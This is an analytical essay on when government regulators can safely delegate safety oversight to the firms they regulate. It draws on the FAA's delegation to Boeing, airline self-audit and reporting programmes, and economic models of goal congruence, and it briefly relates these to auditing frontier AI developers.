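# When regulators can safely delegate safety oversight to industry: trust, shared goals and the step from aviation to AI

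## What it means to delegate safety oversight, and why regulators do it

A government regulator delegates safety oversight when it hands part of its inspecting, testing or certifying to the firm it regulates, or to that firm's employees, while remaining legally responsible for the result. The practice is widespread in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and oversees airlines and manufacturers, traces its use of delegation to 1927, when the government appointed fifty doctors as medical examiners. By the FAA's chronology, private engineers began examining aircraft designs on the government's behalf in 1940. In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks complained at a hearing that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves." He concluded that such a procedure needs "exceptionally critical oversight", and the debate has changed little since.

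Most people hear about delegated safety oversight only when it fails, as it did when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months and killed 346 people. Recently it has also interested people working out who should check the companies that train the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) examines that question and cites the aviation record as a reason to insist on auditors who are independent of the company. Mills, Koliba and Reiss (2018), in *Ensuring Compliance From 35,000 Feet*, are more sympathetic to delegation. They argue that the FAA can rely on what airlines report about themselves because the agency and the airlines both want safety, provided that other checks stay in place.

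Legally, a regulator that delegates gives up very little power. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, the FAA may let a qualified private person carry out the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate, and even issue the certificate. The FAA may withdraw that delegation at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate, and it may reconsider and reverse the private person's decisions. In December 2020 Congress added a limit for design features whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The FAA must itself validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the finding that such a feature meets the standards, unless the task is routine. These powers are strong, but they are useful only if someone at the FAA notices that a decision needs reversing.

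### What a regulator can hand over

Safety oversight has several parts. Somebody decides what counts as safe enough, somebody gathers the evidence, and somebody judges whether the evidence meets the standard. Once the product is in use, somebody also has to report the firm's rule violations. A regulator can delegate any of these tasks without delegating the others.

When regulators delegate oversight, people tend to overlook who writes the test. In 2019 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the arm of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat, abolished the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for plants that joined its new inspection system. Each plant could set its own line speed, based on its ability to keep the process under control. A union sued, arguing among other things that faster lines would harm workers, and a federal court ruled partly in its favour in 2021. FSIS was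 still working on the question in 2026, when it issued *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System*.

In drug approval, manufacturers test their own products and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration then review the data, as MPR News' *Not just airplanes* describes. The Federal Railroad Administration lets the industry judge as well as test, by certifying its own conductors and engineers. Similarly, under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a unit of a company's own employees makes certification findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA also runs voluntary disclosure programmes, in which airlines and their staff report their own violations in return for lighter enforcement.

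The effect of delegation depends on which part of oversight the regulator gives up. A regulator that receives a company's test data can still disagree with the company about what the data show. If it receives only the company's finding, it has to ask for the data first, and it needs a reason to ask. Under voluntary disclosure, it learns only what the firm, or somebody inside the firm, decided to send.

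One can arrange the options roughly by how much the government still does:

- Under traditional meat inspection, which people in the trade call "poke and sniff", federal employees examine the carcasses themselves.
- Under the 2019 hog system, plant employees first remove unfit animals and trim and mark defects, as the FSIS rule requires. Federal inspectors then look at every live animal and every carcass, and they can slow or stop the line, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2019).
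- In aircraft certification under ODA, the company's unit tests and makes findings, and the FAA supervises the unit.
- In workplace safety, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration exempts employers from routine inspections if they join its Voluntary Protection Program and take proactive safety measures.
- In pure self-regulation, an industry association writes a code of conduct and its members follow it or don't. No regulator answers for the result, so this is no longer delegation.

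The order of the middle items is debatable, since the workplace regulator keeps its rules but gives up routine visits, while the FAA keeps watching but delegates many of the findings. The law partly determines how far down the list an agency may go. In 2000 an appeals court stopped the Department of Agriculture from having plant employees do most meat inspection under federal oversight, because the statutes required federal employees to inspect the meat themselves. The judges compared counting oversight as inspection to saying that "umpires are pitchers because they carefully watch others throw baseballs" (Government Executive, *USDA workers must do meat inspections, court rules*, 2000). The FAA faces no such obstacle because Congress explicitly allowed it to delegate.

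### Why regulators do it

The most obvious reason regulators delegate is that they lack the staff to do all the work themselves. In 2019, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA unit, while the FAA team overseeing them had 45 members, including 24 engineers, according to an international panel's findings reported by Claims Journal (2019). Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's deputy administrator, told senators that taking back all certification decisions would require 10,000 more employees and an additional $2 billion. That estimate may be high, since the agency was defending its practice just after a disaster. Companies do much of this work for the FAA. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft, as quoted in *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing* by POGO, a watchdog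 group.

Lower pay makes the shortage worse. Connor Raso, then on the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, pointed out in Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* (2019) that the FAA struggles to attract and keep engineers who can earn more at companies like Boeing. Congress could partly fix this by giving the FAA a larger budget.

The third reason is that much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the firm, a problem that a larger budget would do less to solve. *Regulation as Delegation* (Bamberger, 2006), an article in administrative law, gives the fullest account of why this pushes regulators to delegate. Risk comes from many factors acting together and differs from company to company. Fixed rules cover the factors that are easy to codify and miss the rest, and firms then focus on the rules. In one of Bamberger's examples, neonatal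 clinics faced extra administrative burdens if a newborn died within 30 days. Staff focused on keeping babies alive for 30 days, and long-term survival did not improve. So regulators have increasingly set a broad goal, such as protecting customers' data or preventing violations of securities law, and left each firm to work out what the goal requires of it.

The FAA also argues that delegating routine tasks to outsiders lets its own staff concentrate on new technology and the most safety-critical issues. Defenders of in-house inspection add that businesses have economic reasons to get things right because mistakes bring bad publicity, an argument that Deseret News (2019) reported with some sympathy. After the 737 MAX crashes, Peter Van Doren of the libertarian Cato Institute told reporters that nobody had second-guessed the arrangement for so long "because it was working."

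This case leaves out how delegation affects the regulator over time. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* notes that the FAA has responded to increasingly complex aircraft largely by delegating more. But engineers learn a technology by working on it, so an agency that hands over the difficult work will probably understand the next aircraft less well than the last. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that overseers who cannot maintain their own technical expertise risk becoming "rubber stamps" for the companies' decisions.

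### Agents, hidden knowledge and capture

Delegating oversight creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal (say, a homeowner) hires an agent (a builder), but the agent has its own interests and the principal cannot see all of the work. In delegated oversight, the regulator is the principal and the firm is the agent. Bamberger lists the usual means of control: precise instructions, monitoring, and rewards and punishments. Delegation weakens the first two, because an instruction that leaves the decision to the firm's judgment is no longer precise, and compliance with it is hard to monitor. The regulator can still punish violations, but to set a penalty that deters them, it needs to know what compliance costs the firm and its own chances of catching a violation.

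All of this stems from information asymmetry, meaning that the firm knows more about its product and its own conduct than the regulator does. Bamberger observes that this asymmetry is one of the main reasons to delegate, but also prevents the regulator from monitoring the delegation effectively. The regulator is therefore least able to judge the firm's help in the cases where it most wants that help.

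Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates and may fail to act even on what it knows. The Los Angeles Times' *The FAA has always been cozy with the aviation industry* (2019) called the agency a case study in capture and traced the problem to the agency's founding, when Congress asked it both to regulate aviation and to promote it. Job prospects can also lead to capture, because an official who expects to work for the industry in a few years has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Still, capture explains less than it seems to. Writing in Government Executive, the political scientists Susan Webb Yackee and Simon Haeder did not treat the 737 MAX as an open-and-shut case, because the FAA wanted a safe plane but also did not want to hurt the country's biggest exporter. An agency can be in that position without any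 corruption, whether or not it delegates.

### Sharing a goal and deserving trust

Because agents have their own interests, the obvious safeguard is to delegate only to those who want what the regulator wants. Goal congruence is the degree to which a firm, acting in its own interest, would choose the level of safety the regulator wants. Trust, by contrast, is the regulator's willingness to rely on the firm's word or work without checking all of it, and the firm's willingness to disclose problems without fear that the regulator will use the disclosure against it. Mills and Reiss (2017) argue in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* that collaborative regulation depends on a free flow of information and therefore on trust, but that trust can also lead regulators to ignore warning signs.

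A regulator has good reason to trust a firm only if the firm is honest and competent. A shared goal removes one motive for lying, but it guarantees neither honesty nor competence. Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund whose leaders included two Nobel-winning economists, wanted to measure its financial risks correctly, as a regulator would have wanted, because its own money was at stake. Yet it systematically underestimated them, and its failure threatened its lenders. Relying on its risk estimates would have been a mistake. Conversely, a slaughterhouse's managers might openly call the hygiene rules excessive and lobby to relax them, but still fill in every sampling record truthfully. The regulator could rely on those records even though the managers didn't share its goal.

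### When delegation is likely to go wrong

Raso's analysis for Brookings finds delegation riskiest when a firm has an incentive to keep information from the regulator, which is more likely when other people would suffer the consequences of lax safety. Raso argues that the prospect of being held responsible for a crash did not appear to stop Boeing from cutting corners while it was under pressure from investors and its rival Airbus. Some analysts had expected that prospect to deter aircraft makers, because crashes tend to happen soon after the mistake and investigators can usually establish who made it. Delegation is also riskier when the work is too technically complex to monitor easily, when the agency lacks the staff or experience to monitor it, and when industry has influence over the agency through political power in Congress or the careers of agency officials.

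The list is sensible, and Raso describes it as broadly consistent with earlier academic research, but it comes from one case, chosen because it had failed. The FAA had faced complexity and thin staffing for years while delegation, as Van Doren says, seemed to work, so those two conditions cannot be enough to cause a disaster. Perhaps they do harm mainly when the firm also has something to hide.

Bamberger would find even that too simple, because it assumes that somebody at the firm knows there is something to hide. On Bamberger's account, regulators picture a company either as an "amoral calculator", which obeys the law when it benefits from doing so, or as a "good apple", which wants to comply and only needs clear rules. Both pictures treat the company as a single decision-maker that chooses consciously. But real companies divide the work among many people and build routines so that nobody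 has to think about everything, and these routines can filter out the information about risk that the regulator wanted the firm to find. The filtering is worst where safety slows down the firm's main business. Well-meaning employees can then make a bad decision together without any of them recognising that it is bad.

Bamberger's remedy is to treat firms somewhat as American law already treats government agencies. Congress often gives an agency a vague statute and lets it fill in the details. The agency must then show that it reached its decision rationally, in response to public goals, and in a way others can review. Firms that exercise delegated judgment could face similar demands. Rules could direct managers' attention to particular risks, outsiders could monitor the firms, and regulators could act partly as teachers.

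It is hard to say how much of the trouble comes from people innocently failing to see problems. Bamberger's evidence is mostly financial, and some of it suggests deliberate misconduct. In one survey Bamberger cites, 12 percent of chief financial officers admitted misrepresenting results because senior executives had asked them to, and another 55 percent said they had refused such a request. That looks more like calculation than faulty routine. Either way, a regulator cannot settle the matter by asking whether the people at the firm mean well.

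These arguments, together with the research on aviation, suggest that delegation is safe when the firm's goals match the regulator's, the regulator has good reason to trust the firm, and some checks do not depend on the firm. It is harder to say how far one of these conditions can make up for another. Complete checks would have the regulator redoing all the work, so delegation would save nothing, while checks would be unnecessary if the firm's goals and competence were perfect. With 45 people overseeing 1,500, the FAA was relying heavily on Boeing's goals and on what Boeing told it.

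## Goal congruence: when a firm wants what its regulator wants

The case for letting airlines help oversee their own safety starts from passengers' fear of flying. After a crash, some travellers avoid the airline involved and others stop flying altogether, so that airline's competitors lose money too. Mills and colleagues argue that airlines therefore share the FAA's strong incentive to keep flying safe "regardless of cost". In *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, Mills and Reiss (2014) had already credited much of the success of the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes to this shared goal.

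An airline can't literally pursue safety "regardless of cost". One airline's director of regulatory compliance told the researchers that the company would not buy a new computer system just to remove a quirk in the old one: "Does it make sense to do it? Hell no." An airline can sincerely want to be safe and still want somewhat less safety than its regulator does.

A shared reputation also gives firms only a limited incentive to be safe. If a crash drives passengers away from the whole industry, the careless airline bears only part of the damage, so each airline has some reason to spend less on safety and rely on the others' good record. Mills and colleagues list deepwater drilling among the industries in which one company's failure can hurt every company's reputation, but this shared risk did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. In an earlier study of the spill, two of them,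 Mills and Koliba, concluded that the pursuit of profit had overridden both government controls and professional standards.

What a shared reputation does give airlines is a motive to police each other, since they all gain when the least careful one improves.

### The airline association's audits and data

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) is the main trade association for airlines. Mills's *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance* (2016) uses two of its safety programmes to examine whether an industry's self-regulation supports or displaces government regulation.

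One of them, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), began as a way to save money. In the 1990s, airlines audited each other before forming alliances or selling seats on each other's flights, and they used inconsistent standards. IATA estimated that duplicate audits cost airlines over $3 billion in that decade, and in 2001 it started work on a common audit. Auditors visit an airline every two years and check it against more than 1,000 standards, each at least as strict as its counterpart from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. An airline that corrects the problems they find goes on IATA's registry, and other airlines can read the findings with that airline's permission.

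Few airlines signed up at first, and IATA completed only 39 audits in 2004. That autumn the FAA announced that US airlines could rely on IOSA when they took on foreign partners. In 2006 ICAO issued guidance calling on regulators and airlines to set up self-audits. IATA made the audit a condition of membership in 2009, and 23 airlines lost their membership as a result. By about 2013, 388 airlines held the certification, including 150 outside IATA.

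The other programme, the Safety Trend Evaluation, Analysis and Data Exchange System (STEADES), pools incident reports. It grew out of a system that British Airways and its pilots' union created in 1991 to let employees report incidents without fear of reprisal. Employees filed 2,500 reports in 1992 and over 8,000 in 1999, an increase Mills attributes to growing trust between staff and management. Other airlines wanted to exchange reports. British Airways worried about its legal position if another airline's data became public, so it transferred the exchange to IATA in 2001. A total of 177 airlines contributed over 160,000 anonymised reports in 2013, and each could compare its safety record with the industry's.

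Mills used these histories to test five propositions through process tracing, which means reconstructing from documents and interviews how one event led to another.

- When firms and regulators share a goal, private programmes will complement public ones. Mills found support for this, because regulators used both programmes alongside their own enforcement.
- Regulators with few resources will use private programmes to get data. Mills found support for this as well.
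- Governments will recognise a private programme once many firms have joined. The evidence was mixed, because participation grew sharply only after ICAO had endorsed such programmes.
- Where a public programme already exists, regulators will use a successful private one to complement it. IOSA fitted this.
- Where no public programme exists, politicians will want one, and it may crowd out the private one. STEADES fitted this. In 2014 the European Parliament told the EU's aviation safety agency to build a similar system, and IATA objected that airlines would report less if they had to send voluntary reports to regulators.

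The evidence for these verdicts is limited. Both programmes come from a single association in an industry where, according to Mills, goals match unusually well. Without a comparison industry where they don't match, the study can't show that goal congruence made the difference, and it doesn't measure whether accidents fell. IOSA's history could also be explained more simply by airlines wanting cheaper audits, which they would have wanted whatever they thought about safety. Mills treats the saving as a secondary goal.

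Mills concludes that private programmes can "complement or even replace" public regulation when goals match. This goes further than Mills's earlier report on the FAA's programmes, *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships*, which recommended such partnerships only as a complement to traditional regulation. The history of IOSA fits the earlier view better. Many of the audits IOSA replaced were ones airlines had carried out on each other, and IATA designed it to complement government audits. The dispute over STEADES also shows that airlines can share the regulator's goal and still not want the regulator to see their reports.

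### How close the goals have to be

Mills describes goal congruence as high or low. Economists represent it as a number, using a model of delegation that Bengt Holmström published in 1984. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives a plain account of the model.

Applied to safety oversight, the model assumes that every case, such as a new design feature, needs some level of precaution, t. The firm knows t. The regulator knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 0 is the least that any case needs and 1 is the most. Someone then chooses the actual level, a. The regulator's loss is (a − t)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The firm prefers t − b, which is less than the case needs. The gap b measures how far the firm's goal is from the regulator's, and b = 0 is perfect goal congruence.

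If the regulator lets the firm choose freely, the firm always falls short by b and the regulator's loss is b². If the regulator decides alone, its best guess is 1/2 and its average loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12. Delegation is therefore better when b² is less than 1/12, or when b is below about 0.29. This means the regulator can do better by letting the firm choose than by guessing, even if the firm wants to fall short by more than a quarter of the whole range.

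Regulators can do better than either of those two options by setting a minimum standard and letting the firm choose anything above it. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that a single limit of this kind is the best possible rule in this model, even when complicated or random rules are allowed. Their limit is a maximum because their agent wants too much rather than too little. Reversing the scale turns it into a minimum standard set at b.

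The loss under that rule has two parts. When t is above 2b, the firm would choose more than the minimum anyway, so it falls short by b as before. When t is below 2b, the firm chooses exactly b, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little. The average loss is

(1 − 2b)·b² + ∫₀²ᵇ (b − t)² dt = b² − (4/3)b³.

This stays below 1/12 until b reaches 0.5. At that point the minimum is 1/2 and the firm never wants to exceed it, so the regulator in effect decides alone.

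The regulator could also ask the firm what a case needs and then decide for itself. But the firm has a reason to understate the need, and the regulator knows this, so the firm can convey only rough information. Goltsman and colleagues show that the regulator then loses at least b(1 − b)/3, even if a neutral mediator passes the messages. The table compares the four arrangements for a firm whose goal is fairly close to the regulator's (b = 0.1) and one whose goal is further away (b = 0.3).

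| Arrangement | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Regulator consults the firm, then decides (best case) | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Firm decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Firm decides, above a minimum standard | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the firm whose goals are closer to the regulator's, almost all of the benefit of delegation comes from using the firm's knowledge, and the minimum standard hardly matters. Letting the other firm choose freely is slightly worse than guessing, but adding a minimum standard cuts the loss by 40 percent and makes delegation the best option. Delegation with a minimum standard beats the best possible consultation for any b between 0 and 0.5, whereas free choice does so only when b is below 0.25.

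How closely a firm's goals must match its regulator's before the regulator should delegate depends on how much the regulator knows. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent, rather than just consult it, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A regulator that understands a technology well should therefore demand closer goals before it delegates. Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that an agent who expects a veto proposes whatever will pass. This finding seems to count against the FAA's practice of keeping the power to reverse any decision it delegates, but the model leaves out fraud and incompetence, which are good reasons to keep a veto.

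A regulator of a new technology may not even know which levels of precaution are likely to be needed. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study a principal in that position who wants to minimize the worst possible loss. If the firm's bias, b, is at most 0.5, a fixed minimum standard gives no extra protection, because in some case above the minimum the firm will still fall short by the full b. Random limits do better. When b is 0.5, the worst-case loss is at least 1/4 under any fixed rule, but it falls to 3/16 if the regulator imposes a level of 3/4 one time in three and otherwise lets the firm choose any level from 0 up. In practice, the regulator would take back a random share of the decisions. He and colleagues also show that their best random rule stays optimal when the principal knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias, which matters because a regulator can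 rarely measure b.

### When the closest ally is the wrong choice

In all of these formulas, the regulator's loss from delegating grows as b grows. If several agents are otherwise identical, the principal should therefore pick the one whose goals are closest to its own. Political scientists call this the ally principle. A regulator following it would delegate to the firms that care most about safety.

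But firms also differ in how accurately they judge cases. Suppose one firm wants exactly what the regulator wants but misjudges each case, with errors that average zero and have a variance of 0.02. The regulator's loss from letting it choose is 0.02. A second firm judges every case perfectly, but its goal differs from the regulator's by b = 0.1. Letting this firm choose causes a loss of only 0.01, so it is the better choice. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly finds that a misaligned but capable AI agent can be a better delegate than a perfectly aligned one with limited reach.

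Anesi and Seidmann show that when the gap is of intermediate size, the principal can instead do better with some less expert agent, meaning one who can't tell certain cases apart and so can't exploit the difference between them. This is probably not much use to a safety regulator, which would have to find a firm that couldn't distinguish those particular cases.

Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, raises the more practical problem that an organisation isn't a single agent. In Jo's model, which describes legislatures delegating to government agencies, a subordinate makes an initial choice and the boss can change it, but doing so takes some effort. Knowing this, the subordinate chooses what is closest to their own preference without prompting the boss to step in.

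The same logic applies inside a company. Suppose the regulator wants a precaution level of 10 and production managers want 6. Overruling the managers takes effort, so the head of safety does it only if their proposal is more than 2 away from the level he or she wants. If the head of safety also wants 10, the managers propose 8 and get it. If the head of safety wants 12, they propose 10, so the regulator is better off with a head of safety stricter than itself. But if overruling takes so much effort that either head of safety would accept 6, the managers get 6 whoever holds the job.

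The evidence on whether governments follow the ally principle is mixed. According to Jo's review, one study found that Congress delegated less often when its majority and the president came from different parties, while another found no such pattern in state welfare programmes. Both tests are indirect, because nobody has a good measure of what an agency wants.

### What sets the gap

The delegation model takes b as given, but b depends heavily on how much of the harm from an accident the firm has to bear.

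Suppose a firm spends x on precaution, in millions of dollars, and the expected harm from accidents is H·exp(−x). H is the expected harm with no precaution at all, and each extra million removes about 63 percent of whatever harm remains. Society wants to minimise the total cost,

x + H·exp(−x).

It is worth spending more as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. That stops being true when the remaining expected harm is down to 1, or $1 million. Now suppose that the firm bears only a share s of the harm, so it minimises

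x + s·H·exp(−x).

The firm stops spending on precaution when its own share of the remaining harm falls to 1, which leaves a total harm of 1/s. A firm that bears half the harm therefore leaves twice as much as is best for society, and one that bears a tenth leaves ten times as much. This formula holds only when sH is greater than 1. Otherwise, the firm spends nothing and the harm stays at H.

The firm's spending falls short of the social optimum by ln(1/s) however dangerous the product is. The delegation model also assumes a constant shortfall, b, which it measures on a scale from 0 to 1. If H varies between $100 million and $100 billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely, a firm that bears half the harm has b = 0.1 and a firm that bears an eighth of it has b = 0.3. The limit for unrestricted delegation, b = 0.29, corresponds to bearing about 14 percent of the harm.

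The 14 percent break-even share is too low because the delegation model treats too much precaution as just as bad as too little, whereas with these costs, too little is worse. Using the actual costs, a regulator that decides alone wastes about $1.5 million per case on average. Letting the firm decide wastes about $0.3 million if the firm bears half the harm, but $4.9 million if it bears an eighth. The break-even share rises to about 26 percent. The exact numbers depend on the made-up range for H, but in general, when too little precaution is the more costly mistake, the regulator should require the firm's goals to be closer to its own than the standard model suggests.

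Several things determine s, most obviously liability. Weisman and Van Doren (2020) point out in *The Risk of Too Much Air Safety Regulation* that Boeing paid billions of dollars in compensation to victims' families and airlines after the 737 MAX crashes. If courts always made firms pay for all the harm they caused, s would be 1 and the gap would vanish.

Liability stops working when the harm exceeds what the firm owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it, and a larger award makes no difference because the company is bankrupt either way. Requiring insurance helps, but only up to the limit of the policy. A firm's goals are therefore likely to differ most from the regulator's on the largest disasters, which the regulator cares about most. Aviation mostly avoids this problem because a large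 aircraft manufacturer can pay for a single crash.

Government rescues weaken the incentive in a similar way. In *The Boeing Dilemma*, Van Doren and Weisman (2024) think it possible, perhaps even likely, that the US government would find Boeing's collapse unacceptable. They ask whether the company would be slower to fix its quality problems if it expected a rescue.

Reputation can make up for some of what liability misses. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that even if lawsuits against an airline were limited, "the damage to their reputation would be huge." But reputation disciplines a firm only if customers know which firm is careless and can go elsewhere. Passengers mostly can't tell, partly because, as Mills and colleagues note, the FAA's disclosure programmes keep airlines' reports confidential. Airlines know more about the aircraft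 they buy, but they have little choice of supplier. By 2024 Airbus had almost 62 percent of the market for single-aisle jets, so Boeing did lose business because of its troubles. But airlines save on training by flying one type of aircraft, which discourages them from switching quickly.

Goal congruence also depends on how soon the harm appears and whether anyone can trace it to the firm. If investigators identify the responsible company only half the time, its expected share of the harm is halved. Raso's article for Brookings contrasts aviation with environmental regulation, where the effects of mistakes are harder to pin down and may take decades to show up. By then the company may no longer exist.

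### Whether crashes cost manufacturers enough

Aviation does about as well as any industry could on speed and traceability. A 2019 commentary from the Cato Institute uses this to make the strongest version of the market argument. It points out that asbestos and tobacco companies could deny responsibility for years, which an aircraft maker can't do after a crash. More than one crash can permanently damage a manufacturer, as happened to the British company de Havilland after two of its Comet jetliners crashed in the 1950s. The commentary concludes that manufacturers' interests are "virtually perfectly aligned" with the FAA's in preventing deadly accidents. It also notes that large passenger aircraft had about one fatal accident for every 3 million flights in 2018, even counting the first 737 MAX crash.

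Manufacturers achieved their impressive safety record with the FAA watching and independent investigators studying every major crash, so nobody knows what the record would be with market incentives alone. The Comet also shows the limits of those incentives. De Havilland had as much to lose as any company could, yet it built an aircraft with a fatal defect that only a later investigation identified. The prospect of ruin makes a company try hard to avoid the dangers it knows about, but can't make it aware of dangers it has missed.

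The Hoover commentary has the same weakness. It argues that the 737 MAX might not have been much more dangerous than other planes, because US airlines kept flying it after both crashes and would have been foolish to take a large risk. But the airlines could act only on what they knew, and much of that came from Boeing. Regulators then grounded the plane for almost two years.

Even Van Doren and Weisman, economists who are wary of regulation, accept that the most profitable level of safety may differ from the best one for society. Their reason is that when people are afraid to fly, many of them drive, which is about 100 times more dangerous per mile, and airlines and manufacturers have no reason to count the lives they save by keeping people off the roads. Fear also spreads from one company to the rest of the industry, which they compare to a bank run.

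They use the same point to argue against too much regulation, since expensive safety rules raise fares and higher fares also push people onto the roads. Their 2020 article started from Elwell's estimate of what ending delegation would cost, which they give as $1.8 billion a year. They calculated that fares would rise by about 1.9 percent and that about 46 more people would die on the roads each year. To offset those deaths, ending delegation would have to prevent as many deaths as the two 737 MAX crashes caused about every seven and a half years. The estimate is fragile, though, because the other assumptions they list about how readily people switch to driving would imply anywhere from about 8 to about 300 more road deaths a year.

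The regulator's own goal can also be wrong. In another commentary for the Cato Institute, Van Doren argues that a public safety agency comes under scrutiny only when something goes wrong, so it will always recommend more safety than the public would pay for. If he is right, the regulator is responsible for part of the gap between its goal and the firm's, and closing that gap completely would make flying too expensive. The argument is fair for ordinary safety margins but much less convincing as a defence of the 737 MAX.

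The best reply to the market argument is that the people who make a company's decisions have more immediate worries than a crash. Suppose an aircraft design will fly for 30 years and an executive expects to stay for three. If the risk of an accident is spread evenly over the 30 years, only a tenth of the expected harm falls within the executive's time in the job. Even if the company bore all of the harm, the executive would act as if s were about 0.1. A late delivery, by contrast, affects the next quarter's results and may lose the company a sale to a competitor.

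Owning shares should give executives a reason to prevent future accidents, because the share price should fall as soon as investors expect them. But investors can react only to risks they can see, and they know even less about a company's engineering than the FAA does. Because the costs of delay are visible to everyone, competition, which is supposed to punish unsafe manufacturers, can push them to cut corners before investors see the risks, as it seems to have done at Boeing.

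Boeing's later history also suggests that even a large loss may not correct a company. The crashes led to its first annual loss in more than two decades. Yet in January 2024 a panel came off one of its jets in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place, and Van Doren and Weisman describe the company's quality problems as persistent. In March 2024 Boeing announced that its chief executive would leave, so top managers do sometimes lose their jobs over safety failures, but usually after the failures have happened.

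Regulators could try to bring those consequences closer to the people who set budgets and deadlines. The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019) points out that only lower-level engineers and managers at Boeing took part in certifying the 737 MAX. These employees could face criminal charges for false reports to the government, but prosecuting them would not align their executives' incentives with passengers' safety.

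## Trust between inspectors and firms: how it is built and abused

Even when a firm and its regulator want exactly the same thing, someone has to judge whether the firm's product is safe, and the regulator often can't. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) shows why with one of the simpler tests the FAA requires for a new jet engine, in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into the running engine.

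In the test, the birds have to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so someone has to decide where that is. On most modern engines it is the front edge of the fan blades, but a heavier or faster bird can move the greatest stress elsewhere, such as to the root of the blade. The FAA set the speed at 200 knots and argued that faster birds would put less stress on the blades. The pilots' association doubted this, and critics pointed out that aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots at the heights where they meet birds. Deciding who is right about this one setting, in one test of one part of an aircraft, takes engineers, statisticians and ornithologists, and even they have to rely partly on best guesses.

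Downer argues that the knowledge behind such judgements is mostly tacit, meaning that people learn it by working closely with a technology and can't fully write it down. The FAA would therefore lack it "even with infinite resources", which is a stronger claim than the usual one that the agency is short of staff. Downer's evidence includes a 1989 internal FAA review, which found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. The agency's staff didn't know the system well enough to say how Boeing should test it.

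### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

A regulator that can't judge a machine can still judge the people who build it, which Downer calls "second-order" regulation. The FAA deputised experienced engineers on the manufacturers' payroll to check designs and oversee tests on its behalf, much as Boeing's unit members later did. Its own staff talked with engineers throughout the design process and learned which of them were careful, whom their colleagues respected and who cared mostly about promotion. FAA staff can do this without being able to design an engine, as long as they understand the engineers well enough to know whose doubts to take seriously.

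Regulators elsewhere also judge the people behind a design. One who assessed technology for Britain's Ministry of Defence said that a single company could contain some groups "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others who were perfectly good at safety-critical work. In 1998 the US National Research Council advised the FAA to adopt this approach openly, by examining the competence and integrity of design organisations rather than looking for problems in specific designs.

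If Downer is right, regulatory capture is harder to recognise, because a second-order regulator needs to hear a company's gossip to learn whom to trust. People usually suspect capture when inspectors hear that gossip, are close to the company and depend on it for information. An inspector who knows everybody at the company may be captured or may be very good at the job. The only way to tell is by what the inspector does after learning something the company would rather ignore.

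Downer goes too far, though, in calling criticisms of the system "largely moot" because there are few alternatives. Even a regulator that must rely on company engineers can decide how many of them each official supervises and who else may question their findings. Downer also concedes that engineers who helped build a system are unlikely to be its most impartial judges, and that manufacturers "bet the company" on new designs. An engineer's good reputation comes from past projects and is weak evidence of how they will behave under that kind of pressure.

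Relying on insiders also means accepting their idea of safety. In Downer's example, the industry considers an aircraft safe if it doesn't crash. Advocates of smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, which would help passengers survive a crash, therefore struggled to get the FAA to require them.

Most importantly, the argument applies only to judgements that outsiders can't make. Much of aviation safety doesn't depend on such judgements. For example, anyone with access to the maintenance records can check whether an airline inspected an aircraft on time. The regulator relies on the airline in such cases because it can't check every record and because it wants to hear about mistakes that were never recorded.

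### Getting airlines and their employees to talk

Mills calls the obstacle to trust a "regulation dilemma". A regulator can enforce the rules strictly or cooperate, and a firm can hide its violations or police itself. Both do best when the regulator cooperates and the firm polices itself. But a strict regulator punishes a firm that reports its own violations, and a firm that hides its violations fools a cooperative regulator. In the late 1980s, Continental Airlines hired former FAA inspectors to audit its operations and told its local FAA office about the violations they found, and the FAA fined the airline.

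The FAA had already solved a similar problem with pilots. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread an approach chart, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same chart, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a national reporting system the next year. It realised pilots wouldn't want to confess to the agency that punished them, so it asked NASA to run the system and remove the names from reports. By 2010 NASA had received about 880,000 reports and had never revealed who sent one.

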